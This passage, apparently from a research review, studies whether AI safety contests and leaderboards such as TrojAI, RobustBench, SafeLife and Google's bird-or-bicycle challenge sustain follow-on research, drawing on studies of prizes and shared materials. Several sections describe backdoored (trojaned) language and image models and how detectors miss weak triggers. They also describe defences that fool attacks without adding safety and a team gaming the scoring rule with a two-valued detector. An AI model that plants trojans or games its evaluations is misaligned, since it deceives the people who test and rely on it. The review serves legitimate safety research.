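Outsiders may have taken the data and ignored the leaderboard because entering it was a lot of work. Research code often needs its developers nearby to keep it running, but a TrojAI detector had to run unattended on NIST's machines, so each team had to package it with all the software it needed. The rounds also kept introducing new kinds of model. Reese and colleagues found that a technique that detects trojans in image classifiers often fails on language models, and that teams had to do significant work to adapt. IARPA paid its contracted teams for this work, while the outsiders competing against them did it for scientific credit alone.

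Each time the subject changed, competing again took more effort. Researchers who downloaded the models avoided most of that effort. They could choose the one dataset that suited their method, test it themselves and publish the result without registering. We think this explains the pattern better than a lack of interest in trojans would, but the final report contains no explanation.

IARPA funded TrojAI for as long as its rounds ran, so we can't tell from TrojAI whether a leaderboard survives without funding. The contracted teams finished their work in December, apparently of 2024, which is also the date of the last dataset. Papers by outside researchers from 2025 onwards would be better evidence, because the models are still available now that the contracts have ended.

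### SafeLife's leaderboard and environment

Researchers could also use SafeLife, a simulated world for studying side effects, without appearing on its leaderboard. Partnership on AI's *Introducing the SafeLife Leaderboard* gives an example of a side effect: a household robot fetches coffee quickly but steps on the cat. In SafeLife, an agent has to reach a goal in fragile surroundings while disturbing as little as possible. Software generates new levels so that the agent can't memorise them.

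The leaderboard opened with plenty of room for improvement. Partnership on AI wrote that no AI system came close to the human standard. People can measure their own safety by playing the same levels.

The launch announcement names no entrants and was published too early to list later ones, so we don't count SafeLife as either a success or a failure at attracting entries. We know of one important use of SafeLife, in which Turner and others tested attainable utility preservation, a method Turner had entered in the AI Alignment Prize. The method doesn't need a list of things the agent mustn't break, so SafeLife's fragile world is a natural place to test it.

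A count of leaderboard entries could easily miss this kind of use. Turner's case also shows how an idea contest and a benchmark can help each other. The essay contest had rewarded a general method, and the benchmark let Turner test whether it worked in a more complicated setting.

### How RobustBench scores a model

RobustBench ranks image classifiers by how well they resist adversarial examples. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) wrote that more than 3,000 papers already existed on the subject, but that it was often unclear which defences worked.

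On the main track, an attacker may change each colour value in a CIFAR-10 picture by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A program called AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, trying each one only on the pictures that the model still classifies correctly. The model's robust accuracy is the share of all pictures that it still gets right after all four attacks.

In a small demonstration with 50 pictures and two of the four attacks, the model classifies 46 of the unaltered pictures correctly. The first attack causes errors on 19 of those, and the second on one of the remaining 27. That leaves 26 of the 50 correct, or 52%.

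A program can score defences fairly only if they don't interfere with its tests. Standard attacks often work by calculating a gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's answer. Croce and colleagues therefore exclude models that give no useful gradient, models that respond partly at random, and models that solve an optimisation problem every time they classify an image. Such defences often make attacks harder to run without making the model much safer. The rules exclude some honest work, but they let the organisers compare the remaining models by the same method.

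Entrants need a public paper and normally have to share the trained model, at least with the organisers, who run the evaluation. They apply through a form on the project's code site. Someone who has just finished a paper on defending CIFAR-10 models already has nearly everything needed to complete the form.

### RobustBench entries by year

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) counts 186 models on RobustBench's four tracks for adversarial examples. Comparing this with the count Croce and colleagues published in 2021 shows where the growth came from.

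| Track | Models in 2021 | Models in July 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, limit on each colour value (main track) | 63 | 98 | 35 |
| CIFAR-10, limit on the total change | 18 | 20 | 2 |
| CIFAR-100, which has more categories | 14 | 38 | 24 |
| ImageNet, with larger and more varied photographs | 6 | 30 | 24 |

Almost half of the models on the leaderboard were added after the 2021 count, when no one was offering a prize. The number of models grew fastest on the two harder image datasets, rising from 6 to 30 on ImageNet.

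The models that Croce and colleagues offer for download give a finer picture, since each has a year in its name. They include 75 of the 98 models on the main track and 29 of the 30 on the ImageNet track.

| Year in the name | CIFAR-10 models, main track | Papers they come from | Best robust accuracy | ImageNet models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5 | 5 | 59.5% | 1 |
| 2020 | 21 | 16 | 65.9% | 4 |
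| 2021 | 25 | 10 | 66.6% | 0 |
| 2022 | 10 | 5 | 65.8% | 5 |
| 2023 | 7 | 5 | 71.1% | 11 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 73.7% | 8 |

The number of models on the main track peaked in 2021, but the number of papers peaked in 2020. Teams often enter several versions of the same method, on larger and smaller networks, so the number of papers better measures how many separate projects there were.

Even the 2020 peak in papers had little to do with the leaderboard. Seven of that year's 16 papers had come out by the summer, but Croce and colleagues didn't publish RobustBench until October. The organisers filled their new table with existing models, so we can't read the rise from 5 papers to 16 as a response to the launch.

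After 2021 the main track fell to a steady four or five papers a year. The leading models had become very large, so a newcomer without much computing power had little chance of taking first place. A few groups entered anyway, including one whose two 2024 models ranked 37th and 44th among the downloadable models. Saturation can't explain the drop, because the best model still fails on about a quarter of the images under attack.

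ImageNet had no models from 2021, the busiest year on the main track, and 11 from 2023. Organisers co-authored nine of its 29 models. Without those, there were 2 models from 2022, 5 from 2023 and 8 from 2024, so outside interest was still growing in the last year with any entries. Some researchers had moved from the main track to ImageNet, a harder test on the same site, so the decline on the main track was partly due to that move rather than a loss of interest.

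### Why RobustBench's entries stopped

Bunzel reports that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so by July 2026 the leaderboard had gone at least a year and a half without a new one. Researchers may have stopped working on the problem or stopped submitting models, or the maintainers may have stopped adding them.

Research on the problem continued after RobustBench's record ended. Bunzel cites a 2025 conference paper on adversarial training, the usual way of building these defences, and suggests extending his own comparison to newer robust models, which implies that such models exist. The July 2026 study that used the photographs from the NIPS 2017 competition also belongs to this field.

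The other two explanations, fading interest and a lapse in upkeep, are harder to choose between. Interest usually fades over several years, as it did on the main track after 2021. But in 2024 the main track had as many new models as in 2023, and ImageNet had more from outsiders than in any earlier year. Then new models stopped appearing on both. We think a lapse in upkeep is more likely, because it would affect every track at once. A list of unanswered requests to the maintainers would settle the question.

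RobustBench's public signs of upkeep are confusing. In June 2025 its website still listed more than 120 models, the same figure as in the 2021 paper, although the organisers had added dozens since. The latest news item in the project's documentation is from May 2022, but the leaderboard includes models from two years after that. Someone changed the project's code as late as about March 2025. The old figure and news could easily have led a visitor to think the site was abandoned when it wasn't, and the code change could have made it look active when nobody was adding models.

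Maintaining a leaderboard includes correcting old scores as well as adding new models. MeanSparse, a 2024 model, had a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would still put it first on the main track. In the table of downloadable models, it is listed at 73.10%, in second place. The organisers publish the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved, so somebody presumably found a better attack than AutoAttack.

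### What VanillaBench did with the old entries

Researchers can still learn something from a leaderboard that has stopped growing. Bunzel wanted to know how much ordinary accuracy a model gives up to become robust, which papers on defences seldom make clear. For all 186 models he calculated

accuracy gap = robust model's accuracy − ordinary model's accuracy,

with both measured on pictures that nobody had altered. The MeanSparse model classifies 93.6% of such pictures correctly and the best ordinary model 99.5%, so its gap is −5.9 percentage points.

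The average gap on the main track was −12.0 points. Part of this gap comes from comparing older or smaller networks with the best model ever built for the task. When Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the average shrank to −7.6. On ImageNet it shrank from −17.9 to −8.5. Only about half of the models had an exact match, but the average for those alone was similar on the main track, at −7.9.

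We'd grade this as an extension, because it measures a drawback that the original leaderboard left out. Bunzel, who was not an organiser, did the work without a prize or new entries. He could do it because RobustBench had recorded the accuracy, design and year of every model in one place, which was much more useful to him than a list of winners would have been.

Croce and colleagues cite 16 papers that had used the leaderboard in other ways by 2021. Half refer to the leaderboard itself, and the rest use its downloadable models, for instance to test new attacks. The organisers may have written some of the 16 themselves.

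All this is good evidence that RobustBench was useful, but weaker evidence that it sustained research. Researchers needed a finished paper to enter, and most would probably have written it anyway. They had already published thousands of papers on adversarial examples, so removing a hundred or so entries would have little effect on the total. The leaderboard probably helped researchers compare their work more than it motivated them to do it.

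### Google's bird-or-bicycle challenge

Two years before RobustBench, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed something more ambitious, a contest with no closing date and a large prize pool. The group was mostly from Google Brain and included Paul Christiano, who was also paying for the AI Alignment Prize at the time.

"Unrestricted Adversarial Examples" argued that limiting attackers to tiny changes missed much of the danger, because a real attacker could rotate a picture or look for one that the model gets wrong. The contest it proposed would allow any picture that clearly showed either a bird or a bicycle. The model could answer "bird" or "bicycle", or decline to answer, and a single confident mistake would break the defence.

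Half of the prize pool would go to the first defence that survived 90 days of attacks, and the other half to people who broke defences. The organisers hadn't decided the size of the pool. Every week they would collect the attackers' pictures and show each one to at least three people, and a picture wouldn't count if any of them was unsure what it showed. Every few weeks, a board of reviewers would choose the most promising defences and offer a small reward for breaking each one.

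The organisers began with a warm-up that a program could score, to test their system. It included three fixed attacks, one that rotated and shifted the pictures and two that changed their pixels. The main contest would begin once somebody had convincingly beaten all three.

This table shows the leading entries on the bird-or-bicycle leaderboard of the *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*. Each figure is the model's accuracy when it may decline to classify a fifth of the images.

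| Date | Entrant | Rotating and shifting | SPSA pixel attack | Boundary pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | Google Brain | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| October 2018 | Google Brain | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| January 2019 | Hongyang Zhang and Xin Li | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| December 2019 | Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Only two of these came from outside Google Brain. The scoreboard's front page shows only the best few models, so other teams may have entered and done worse. The organisers also set up a simpler task with a much smaller network, for which the front page lists only their own two models.

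Uesato already had ties to the project. He had helped invent the SPSA attack, and Brown and colleagues thanked him for comments on their paper. His entry was still a success, but it is weaker evidence of the challenge's reach than one from an unconnected group would have been.

After Qin and Uesato's entry received perfect scores, the organisers wrote that they were verifying it and preparing to launch the full contest. That notice was still on the page in November 2025, almost six years later. As far as the public record shows, the contest never began, and nobody has won the promised prize.

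### Why RobustBench drew more entries

RobustBench and the Google challenge both dealt with image classifiers that an attacker can fool, and both published data and code and kept a public table of results. The challenge also promised money, but its leading results came from two outside teams, while RobustBench's main track collected 98 models.

| | RobustBench | Google's challenge |
|---|---|---|
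| What attackers may do | Make small changes to a given picture | Warm-up: three fixed attacks. Contest: any clear picture of a bird or bicycle |
| Result | A percentage | Warm-up: percentages. Contest: broken or unbroken |
| Who scores it | A program | Warm-up: a program. Contest: at least three people for each picture |
| What an entrant needs | A paper and a model, usually for a test that the field already used | A model for a new task |
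| What the organisers did | Added models until about 2024 | Ran the warm-up but didn't launch the contest |

The gap in numbers is larger than the difference in enthusiasm, because RobustBench counts several versions of one method separately and its organisers took many models from existing papers. Hongyang Zhang's method, TRADES, appears on both leaderboards. The model on RobustBench is a CIFAR-10 model he had already trained with TRADES for a paper, but for the challenge, he and Li had to prepare a model for a new set of pictures. We suspect this difference in effort is the main reason for the gap.

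Entrants also got less credit for that extra effort. Reviewers knew CIFAR-10, so a better score on it could be the main result of a paper. Brown and colleagues expected the warm-up to attract many "uninteresting defenses" that beat the fixed attacks and nothing else. They built one themselves, which added random noise to each picture to disrupt the boundary attack and reported every answer as a plain yes or no, leaving the SPSA attack with no gradient to estimate. It stopped both pixel attacks without making the model safer. Because the organisers had shown that a good score might mean little, researchers had less reason to work for one.

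Croce and colleagues later cited this fake defence in support of their rules for RobustBench, which forbid three things, including random responses and missing gradients. RobustBench succeeded partly because its organisers had learned from the challenge, so the two cases are not independent.

Difficulty probably mattered. The warm-up was easy enough for one team to get every picture right within 15 months, but the planned contest was so hard that one mistake in 90 days, under anyone's attack, would have ended a team's chances. There was no stage of intermediate difficulty. On RobustBench, the downloadable models on the main track range from about 41% to 74%, so a team with a modest improvement still had something to report.

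Human scoring can't explain the small number of entries, because the warm-up didn't use it. Human scoring may be one reason the main contest never started. The organisers would have needed people to judge pictures every week, a board to hear appeals, and enough money for all the rewards. A program can repeat AutoAttack's four attacks on a new model with far less work.

Depending on volunteers also seems risky. RobustML, an earlier website, collected defences and relied on other researchers to attack them. Croce and colleagues write that researchers didn't do this often enough, so the site no longer gave a full picture of the field. RobustBench also invites outside attacks, but it still has AutoAttack's score when nobody submits one.

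Upkeep is the clearest difference after December 2019. Once Qin and Uesato had beaten the warm-up, a new entrant could at best equal their score, and only the organisers could provide the next task. A lack of interest in the subject can't explain what followed, because researchers were still working on closely related problems. The RobustBench table includes models from 16 papers dated 2020 and 10 dated 2021.

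The promise of money had little visible effect. Teams didn't know how large the prize would be and couldn't win it until the main contest opened. A generous prize with a fixed date might have drawn more teams, as it did for the Inverse Scaling Prize, which received 99 entries. But keeping the challenge's data and code available after 2019 wasn't enough to produce a stream of new entries at the top of its table.

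These two cases differ in too many ways for us to measure each cause separately. If we were designing a leaderboard, we would first ask researchers which models they had already trained, then build a test that accepted those models.

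## Statistical studies of prizes, shared resources and benchmarks

Studies that cover many cases and include a comparison group can separate causes better than a comparison of two leaderboards. Researchers have done such studies on scientific prizes, laboratory materials and AI benchmarks. None covers AI safety contests, but together they test several mechanisms that might keep people working after a contest ends.

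### Matched comparisons and natural experiments

Anyone who counts papers on a topic before and after a prize will probably find growth, because most of science is growing. A matched comparison corrects for this by pairing each prizewinning topic with similar topics that didn't win. Researchers then compare the changes in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences:

estimated effect = change in the prizewinning group − change in the comparison group

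Suppose a topic had 20 papers a year before a prize and 50 a year a decade later, while a similar topic without a prize went from 20 to 40. The estimated effect is 30 − 20, or 10 papers a year. This is right only if the two topics would have grown equally without the prize. Similar growth in the past makes that more plausible, but the judges may have chosen the prizewinning topic because they could see it was about to grow quickly.

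A natural experiment gets around this problem. In one, an outside event changes conditions for one group and not another, for reasons unrelated to either group's prospects. Shared materials need this kind of test because scientists are more likely to share, store and promote their best work, which would attract more research even if sharing had no effect. When a material suddenly becomes easier to get, at a time not chosen by the researchers who want it, its quality stays the same. If its use then rises faster than that of similar materials whose availability didn't change, easier access is the most likely reason.

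### Topics that won scientific prizes

Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2020), in *Scientific Prizes and the Extraordinary Growth of Scientific Topics*, studied 405 prizes awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. They linked each award to the topics on which the winner had published at least ten papers, which gave them 11,539 prizewinning topics in 19 disciplines. They compared each of these with five topics in the same discipline that had not won. The two groups had to match on six measures, including papers, citations and the number of newcomers, in each of the ten years before the award.

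Ten years after the award, the prizewinning topics had 40% more papers and 33% more citations a year than the matched topics. They also had 55% more continuing researchers and 37% more newcomers. The gap opened in the first year and was wider after ten years than after five, so brief publicity can't explain it.

Topics varied widely around this average. About 60% of the prizewinning topics grew faster than the topics they were matched with, compared with the roughly 50% we would expect if prizes made no difference.

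Jin and colleagues also checked whether grants could explain the result. For 2,853 topics funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, funding stayed flat after the prize while research grew. This makes funding a less likely explanation for those topics, though the comparison leaves out other funders. Topics whose prizes included money had only 1.9% more growth in citations, after allowing for other features of the prize. Growth was more strongly associated with how recently the winner had started working on the topic than with prize money.

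These results count against the idea that research needs a shared artifact to last, because the topics grew for a decade even though a medal provides no dataset. However, Jin and colleagues didn't separate topics that already had shared data or materials from those without, so some of the growth may have depended on these resources. They also describe their results as non-causal, since prize committees may be good at picking topics that would have grown anyway.

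The larger difficulty is that these prizes recognise past work and don't invite entries. When a committee honours a career, other scientists learn that the topic has produced something important. Entrants to an AI safety essay contest attempt a question that may have produced very little so far. The method would also be hard to apply to these contests because it needs ten years of records from before the award, and both questions in the AI Alignment Awards were less than ten years old when the contest ended.

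### Moving biological materials to a central collection

Biologists often need physical materials, such as cell lines or microorganisms, to build on each other's experiments. Biological resource centres store these materials, check that they are correctly labelled, and supply them to other laboratories. In *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, Furman and Stern (2011) tried to separate the effect of such a centre from the tendency of materials from important discoveries to end up in one.

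MIT News' *How research goes viral* describes a study of materials that had suddenly moved from less accessible collections to the American Type Culture Collection, the largest such centre in the world. The study compared 108 articles whose materials had moved with 108 similar articles whose materials had not become easier or harder to get. After the move, citations to the first group rose by 57% to 135%. Citations rose by 70% for articles in leading biology journals and by 116% for those in lesser-known journals.

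The larger gain for lesser-known journals suggests that the centre did more than make samples easier to get. Biologists had good reason to be careful about materials, since one woman's cancer cells had contaminated dozens of supposedly different cell lines between the 1960s and the 1990s. A sample from a centre that checks its stock is easier to trust, especially if the original paper appeared in an obscure journal. The study therefore measured the combined effect of access and checking. A contest organiser who puts a dataset online without checking its labels provides only access.

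Citations also leave some doubt about how much use increased, because a central collection might make researchers more likely to cite the original article as well as more likely to use the material. *Quantifying the impact of biobanks and cohort studies* (2025) examined a similar kind of resource, collections of human samples and medical data. It found that, on average, 41.1% of articles cited none of a biobank's reference papers, so a change in citing habits could easily look like a change in use. It also found that 59.6% of the articles had a member of the biobank as a co-author, so they wouldn't count as follow-on work by our definition.

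### Cheaper access to engineered mice

A dispute over laboratory mice provided a better natural experiment. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two ways of altering mouse genes, Cre-lox and Onco. Its licence required researchers to report progress every year, limited how they shared mice with colleagues, and gave DuPont a claim on income from any commercial product. Researchers could try to avoid the licence by breeding a new kind of mouse, but that took at least 18 months and might still infringe the patents.

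The NIH reached agreements with DuPont in 1998 for Cre-lox mice and in 1999 for Onco mice. The agreements let academic researchers use the mice under a simple, free licence, and the Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit mouse supplier, would distribute them. Nothing changed for "knock-out" mice, made by a third method, because the University of Utah had never enforced its patent on them.

*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) tracked citations to 2,171 articles that each introduced a new mouse. The agreements covered 130 of these mice, and the other 2,041 were knock-out mice or mice with natural mutations. The table shows how citations to the 130 articles changed relative to the rest, after a lag of about two years for new research to be published.

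| Citations counted | Change after the agreements |
|---|---|
| All citations | +30% |
| First three years after the lag | +22% |
| Later years | +43% |
| Cre-lox mice only (28 articles) | +47% |
| Onco mice only (102 articles) | +27% |
| By senior authors who hadn't cited the article before | +38% |
| By senior authors who had cited it before | +13%, which could be chance |

Access is a convincing explanation for several reasons. Researchers hadn't expected the agreements when they came, and until then citations to the affected mice had followed a similar trend to citations to knock-out mice. The increase was also larger for Cre-lox mice, which had been harder to get than Onco mice. The Jackson Laboratory had been supplying Onco mice for years in defiance of DuPont, so the agreement on those changed less. We give this last comparison less weight because there were only 28 Cre-lox articles.

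Most of the increase came from people who were new to a particular mouse, as we'd expect if the cost of starting had been keeping them out. They also used the mice for a wider range of subjects. In the published version of the paper, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) found no reduction in the creation of new mice, although free access could have discouraged scientists from making them, since other people would share the benefit.

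The percentages are increases over existing use. Articles on Cre-lox mice received about 15 citations a year, and those on Onco mice about 12, so biologists already wanted these animals. Contest organisers can't assume the same demand for a new dataset, and a 30% increase adds nothing if nobody uses it. The study also doesn't show that biologists did more research in total, because some may have switched from one mouse to another. A safety funder might welcome that switch if it drew people away from less important questions.

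Together, the two biology studies are the best evidence we have that access itself keeps people working with a material. They apply most directly to artifacts that are expensive to replace, such as the thousands of models with trojans that TrojAI released, and less to easily replaced ones, such as the NIPS 2017 photographs.

### How AI researchers choose datasets

Most AI datasets are free to download, so access can't explain why some are so much more popular than others. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured how unequal their use was. Their records came from Papers With Code, a site that listed machine learning papers along with the datasets they used. For each of 133 tasks, such as sentiment analysis, they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income:

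Gini = average difference in use between two datasets ÷ (2 × average use)

The Gini coefficient is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally and 1 if they use only one. Suppose papers used a task's five datasets 12, 3, 3, 1 and 1 times. The average difference between two of these counts is 4.8 and the average count is 4. The Gini is the first figure divided by twice the second, or 4.8 ÷ 8 = 0.60. The median Gini across tasks in 2020 was also 0.60. After allowing for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the Gini had risen by 0.113 since 2015.

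Twelve institutions introduced the datasets behind more than half of the 43,140 uses in one part of the study. In most tasks, researchers created more datasets than they borrowed from other tasks, but they used the borrowed ones more. The true inequality in use was probably greater, because Koch and colleagues left out datasets that only their creators had used.

A new contest dataset therefore has to compete with a few established ones that reviewers already know. Koch and colleagues call this a Matthew effect, in which datasets that are already popular attract still more use. The pattern was weaker in language research, where inequality in dataset use rose more slowly and researchers more often used datasets built for their own task. This is mildly encouraging for safety contests about language models, though the study ended in 2020, before most of those contests took place.

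### Benchmarks that caught on and benchmarks that didn't

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) tracks 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language, using data from the same site. All had at least one result, but only 51% had results from three or more dates. At that rate, about four of SafeBench's eight winners would meet this modest standard.

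Ott and colleagues also sorted 1,079 histories of top scores by shape. In 43% the scores kept rising, in 35% they rose early and then levelled off, and in 22% they stalled before a sudden jump. But these histories came from only 654 of the benchmarks, because the study included only histories with at least five record scores over at least a year. A flat line is also hard to interpret, since it can mean saturation, stalled methods or lost interest.

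Research on a task often outlasted any one benchmark. Researchers kept setting record scores on every language task that became established, even as many individual benchmarks became inactive. For a safety funder, an inactive leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that people have abandoned its question.

In a part of the study especially relevant to our question, Ott and colleagues took datasets whose first results dated from 2018 and compared 20 of the most used with 20 of the least used.

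| Feature | Most used (20 datasets) | Least used (20 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical number of papers with results | 14 | 2 |
| Had its own public leaderboard | 7 | 0 |
| Came from a competition | 2 | 3 |
| First or last author at a top company or university | 10 | 4 |
| Typical number of kinds of task | 2 | 1 |

They had expected both leaderboards and competitions to go with heavier use, but only leaderboards did. If leaderboards had no connection with popularity, the chance that all seven datasets with leaderboards would fall in the more popular group would be about 0.4%. The result for competitions is much less informative because only five of the datasets came from one, which is too few to rule out a substantial effect in either direction.

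The leaderboards may not have caused the popularity. Ott and colleagues note that teams providing a leaderboard have probably also made their datasets easier to use. The popular datasets more often came from famous institutions, whose work gets attention anyway. Some teams may have built a leaderboard because their dataset was already becoming popular. Of the 20 most popular datasets, 13 had no leaderboard of their own, so a dataset could become popular without one.

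This study also gives a reason to read the papers that cite a dataset instead of only counting them. In a sample of 365 papers that cited a benchmark's original paper, only a small fraction reported a result on the benchmark, and 14 set a new record. Judging by the same sample, Papers With Code contained only about a third of published record scores, so some benchmarks that looked neglected may have had more users than the site recorded.

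### Who improves the scores

Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021), in *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, studied the researchers behind about 2,000 results on 25 popular benchmarks. They grouped them into communities using links beyond shared authorship. Communities that kept working on a benchmark and combined different kinds of institution were more likely to raise the top score. Ott and colleagues describe the leading groups as long-term collaborations, mostly between American or Asian universities and large technology companies.

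A safety leaderboard may therefore depend more on keeping a few strong groups than on attracting many people to try it once. But the 25 benchmarks averaged about 80 results each, and Martínez-Plumed and colleagues warn against extending their findings beyond the popular benchmarks they chose. They did not compare these with benchmarks that failed. Groups that persisted may also have done better because they had more money and staff.

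### Datasets in two smaller fields

Two studies from 2026 looked at fields closer in size to AI safety. *LAND* (2026) covers neuromorphic engineering, which designs sensors and computers inspired by the brain. It found that researchers cited about 14 datasets for each new one released. The study cautions that the situation is more complicated than this ratio suggests, so the ratio alone may not indicate healthy reuse.

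*Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) examined 204 papers that used open data to study how people learn. Of the 172 datasets in those papers, 67% had already been published elsewhere. The sample included three winners of a prize for educational datasets, two of which were used six times each and the third once. Several of the other reused datasets came from competitions, including one on automatic essay scoring.

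Three datasets are far too few to estimate the effect of a prize, and the study didn't follow datasets that lost, so we can't tell whether winning helped. The three datasets do fit the pattern in Koch's and Ott's much larger samples, where use varied widely even among published datasets.

### Prize money and time spent on Kaggle

A larger prize might make up for a dull task or an unfamiliar dataset. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, has run enough of them to give some idea of whether it does. In 2019, Bratholm, Gerrard and colleagues used Kaggle to run a contest on predicting magnetic interactions between atoms in a molecule, which they describe in *A community-powered search of machine learning strategy space* (2020). The contest lasted 13 weeks and paid $30,000 in five prizes, and 2,700 teams entered.

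That comes to about $11 per team, compared with $375 per entry in the first round of the AI Alignment Prize. Entrants told the organisers they liked that the problem was important and the data were clean and manageable. People who enter for fun may not want to admit an interest in money, but most teams must have had a reason other than $11. Kaggle also had a large community of people who enjoyed this sort of contest, which no organiser of a safety prize could create in a few months.

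Bratholm and colleagues plotted prize pools against the number of teams for open Kaggle contests with cash prizes over the previous five years, to put their own turnout in context. They didn't calculate how strongly the two were related, so a funder can't use their chart to estimate how many more teams a doubled prize would attract. Even a strong relationship would be hard to interpret, because prizes weren't assigned at random and sponsors who offer more money may also have more interesting problems or better publicity.

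Bratholm and colleagues also measured the number of days between each team's first and last submission. Many teams were active for only a day or two, but for most the gap was more than three weeks. They conclude that most teams stayed engaged throughout the contest. We think that goes too far, because three weeks is less than a quarter of the 13-week contest, and a team that submitted once in June and once in August would appear to have been active all summer.

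The best model's error fell about twelvefold in the first week and only another fourfold over the next twelve weeks. The organisers suggest that they might have learned almost as much from a shorter contest. Entrants also published some of their code during the contest, partly because Kaggle gave awards for sharing, and others adapted it. A competition can therefore avoid some of the secrecy that Marot and colleagues describe. But the measurements of activity stop on the closing date, so they can't show whether anyone continued without a prize to win.

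### Applying the results to a small field

AI safety has had too few contests for a study like Jin's. Earlier sections described four idea contests and five that released material, counting repeated contests once. If we ranked all nine by follow-on work and every contest that released material ranked above every idea contest, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 126. But if the idea contest ranked higher in three of the 20 possible pairs of one contest from each group, the probability of a result at least that lopsided would rise above 5%. Even if the two groups separated completely, the type of question each contest asked could explain the difference instead of the released material.

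Small numbers of papers cause a similar problem. If outsiders publish three papers a year with a safety dataset, an increase as large as the one for the mice would bring that to about four, and nobody could distinguish one extra paper from ordinary variation between years.

A matched comparison can also exaggerate an effect when researchers move between the groups. Suppose 40 researchers are split equally between two questions, and a contest on one question attracts five people from the other, leaving 25 and 15. The first question now has 67% more researchers than the second, though it grew by only 25% and the field didn't grow. This is a minor problem in a discipline with thousands of topics, but it could be serious in AI safety, where the same people keep appearing in different contests.

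We are most confident that the finding of very uneven use carries over, since it appears in large and small fields and in AI itself. The benefit of easier access probably carries over too, at least for materials that people already want and can't easily make, but the size of that benefit probably doesn't. We are least confident in applying Jin's results to idea contests, because a famous prize for established work has little in common with a call for essays.

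A funder could get better evidence by running a small experiment. After a contest like SafeBench, it could randomly choose four of the eight winning benchmarks to get a maintained leaderboard, then count outside use of all eight for several years. Because the choice would be random, the benchmarks' quality and their makers' fame wouldn't consistently favour either group. An experiment with eight benchmarks could detect only a large effect, but several funders could run the same experiment and combine their results.

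## Audits of what leaderboard work achieves

A leaderboard can keep people busy for years without bringing them closer to solving the problem. TrojAI is an unusually good place to check for this because its evaluators kept the trojan detectors that teams submitted and later tested many of them on models the teams hadn't prepared for.

### Detectors built for one round

The evaluators wanted to know whether teams had learned to recognise trojans in general or only those in a particular round. They ran detectors from each of three image-classifier rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) on the models from the other two. Reese and colleagues report that a team from Arm and the University of California, San Diego, did well on its own round, December, but poorly on the other two. SRI's February detectors also did much worse on the earlier rounds.

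One team, from Perspecta, Purdue and Rutgers, did improve. Its August detectors were poor at finding February's trojans, but by February it had detectors that did well on the August and February rounds and passably on December's. All three rounds used image classifiers, though, so this was an easy test of generality. Most detectors can't run on a different kind of model.

The evaluators also checked for overfitting within the February round, using the public training models and two hidden sets. Three early entries from the Perspecta team did very well on the training models but badly on both hidden sets. The team's next entry did worse on the training models but better on the hidden sets, and passed the round. If teams had been learning about the first hidden set by submitting repeatedly, they would have scored much better on it than on the second. The evaluators found no such gap, so the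 scores fairly measured how well detectors did on that round's trojans.

To find out what made a trojan hard to detect, the evaluators trained a simple decision tree to imitate each of 14 detectors, then measured how much each property of a model affected the result. In the February round, changing the network's design shifted accuracy by only about half a percentage point. But across the programme, detectors were extremely sensitive to the kind of trigger and to training settings, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. This is a serious weakness because an attacker who trains the model can choose all of them. The exact effects are uncertain because the evaluators had about 300 models from a round that allowed some 900 million combinations of settings.

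Some teams also put effort into optimizing for the scoring rule instead of improving detection. Under cross-entropy loss, a detector that gives a clean model a 99.9% chance of containing a trojan is penalized 6.9, but one that gives it a 90% chance is penalized only 2.3. A team can therefore lower its loss by avoiding extreme probabilities, even if its detector gets no better at telling the models apart. In the twelfth round, one team submitted a detector that could output only 0 or 0.92.

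| Entry from the same team | Loss (lower is better) | AUC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Two possible answers | 0.147 | 0.958 |
| Full range of answers | 0.244 | 0.992 |

AUC is the chance that a detector rates a model with a trojan as more suspicious than a clean one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The two-answer version had the lowest loss of the round, but the other version was better at separating models with trojans from clean ones. Partly because of cases like this, the organisers added AUC as an official measure.

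### Trojans that work only some of the time

If thousands of people use a model, a trojan that works on only a third of attempts could still do plenty of damage, and an attacker can plant it with fewer altered training examples than one that works every time would need.

The official rounds left out weaker trojans. In the language-model round of April 2024, NIST accepted a model with trojans only if every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University later examined models that NIST had trained but not used, and found 12 that performed well on ordinary questions but whose triggers all fell below that limit. They then ran the best detector from each team on these models. The four detectors with perfect scores on the official test varied widely on the weaker trojans, and the worst of the four did about as well as guessing.

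Twelve models is a very small sample. If the researchers had compared them with 12 clean ones, for instance, a detector guessing at random would have scored below 0.38 or above 0.62 about a third of the time. A fall from 1 to about 0.5 is too large for chance alone to explain, but we wouldn't use this test to rank the four detectors.

An earlier round, on models that answer questions about a text, had a much more reassuring result. The researchers ran every team's submissions on trojans that were far less effective than the official ones, and the typical AUC fell by less than 0.05. Weak trojans therefore don't always defeat detectors, but nobody could have predicted from the leaderboard which round's detectors would still work on them.

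TrojAI made progress on its question. Its teams developed two workable approaches, one that looks for anomalies in a model's internal numbers and another that tries to reconstruct the trigger. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining detectors from a single team. The evaluators could discover this only because they had collected rival entries in one place. But Reese and colleagues describe trojans in large language models as an unsolved problem, and nobody can yet be sure of removing a trojan completely.

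### Safety scores that follow general ability

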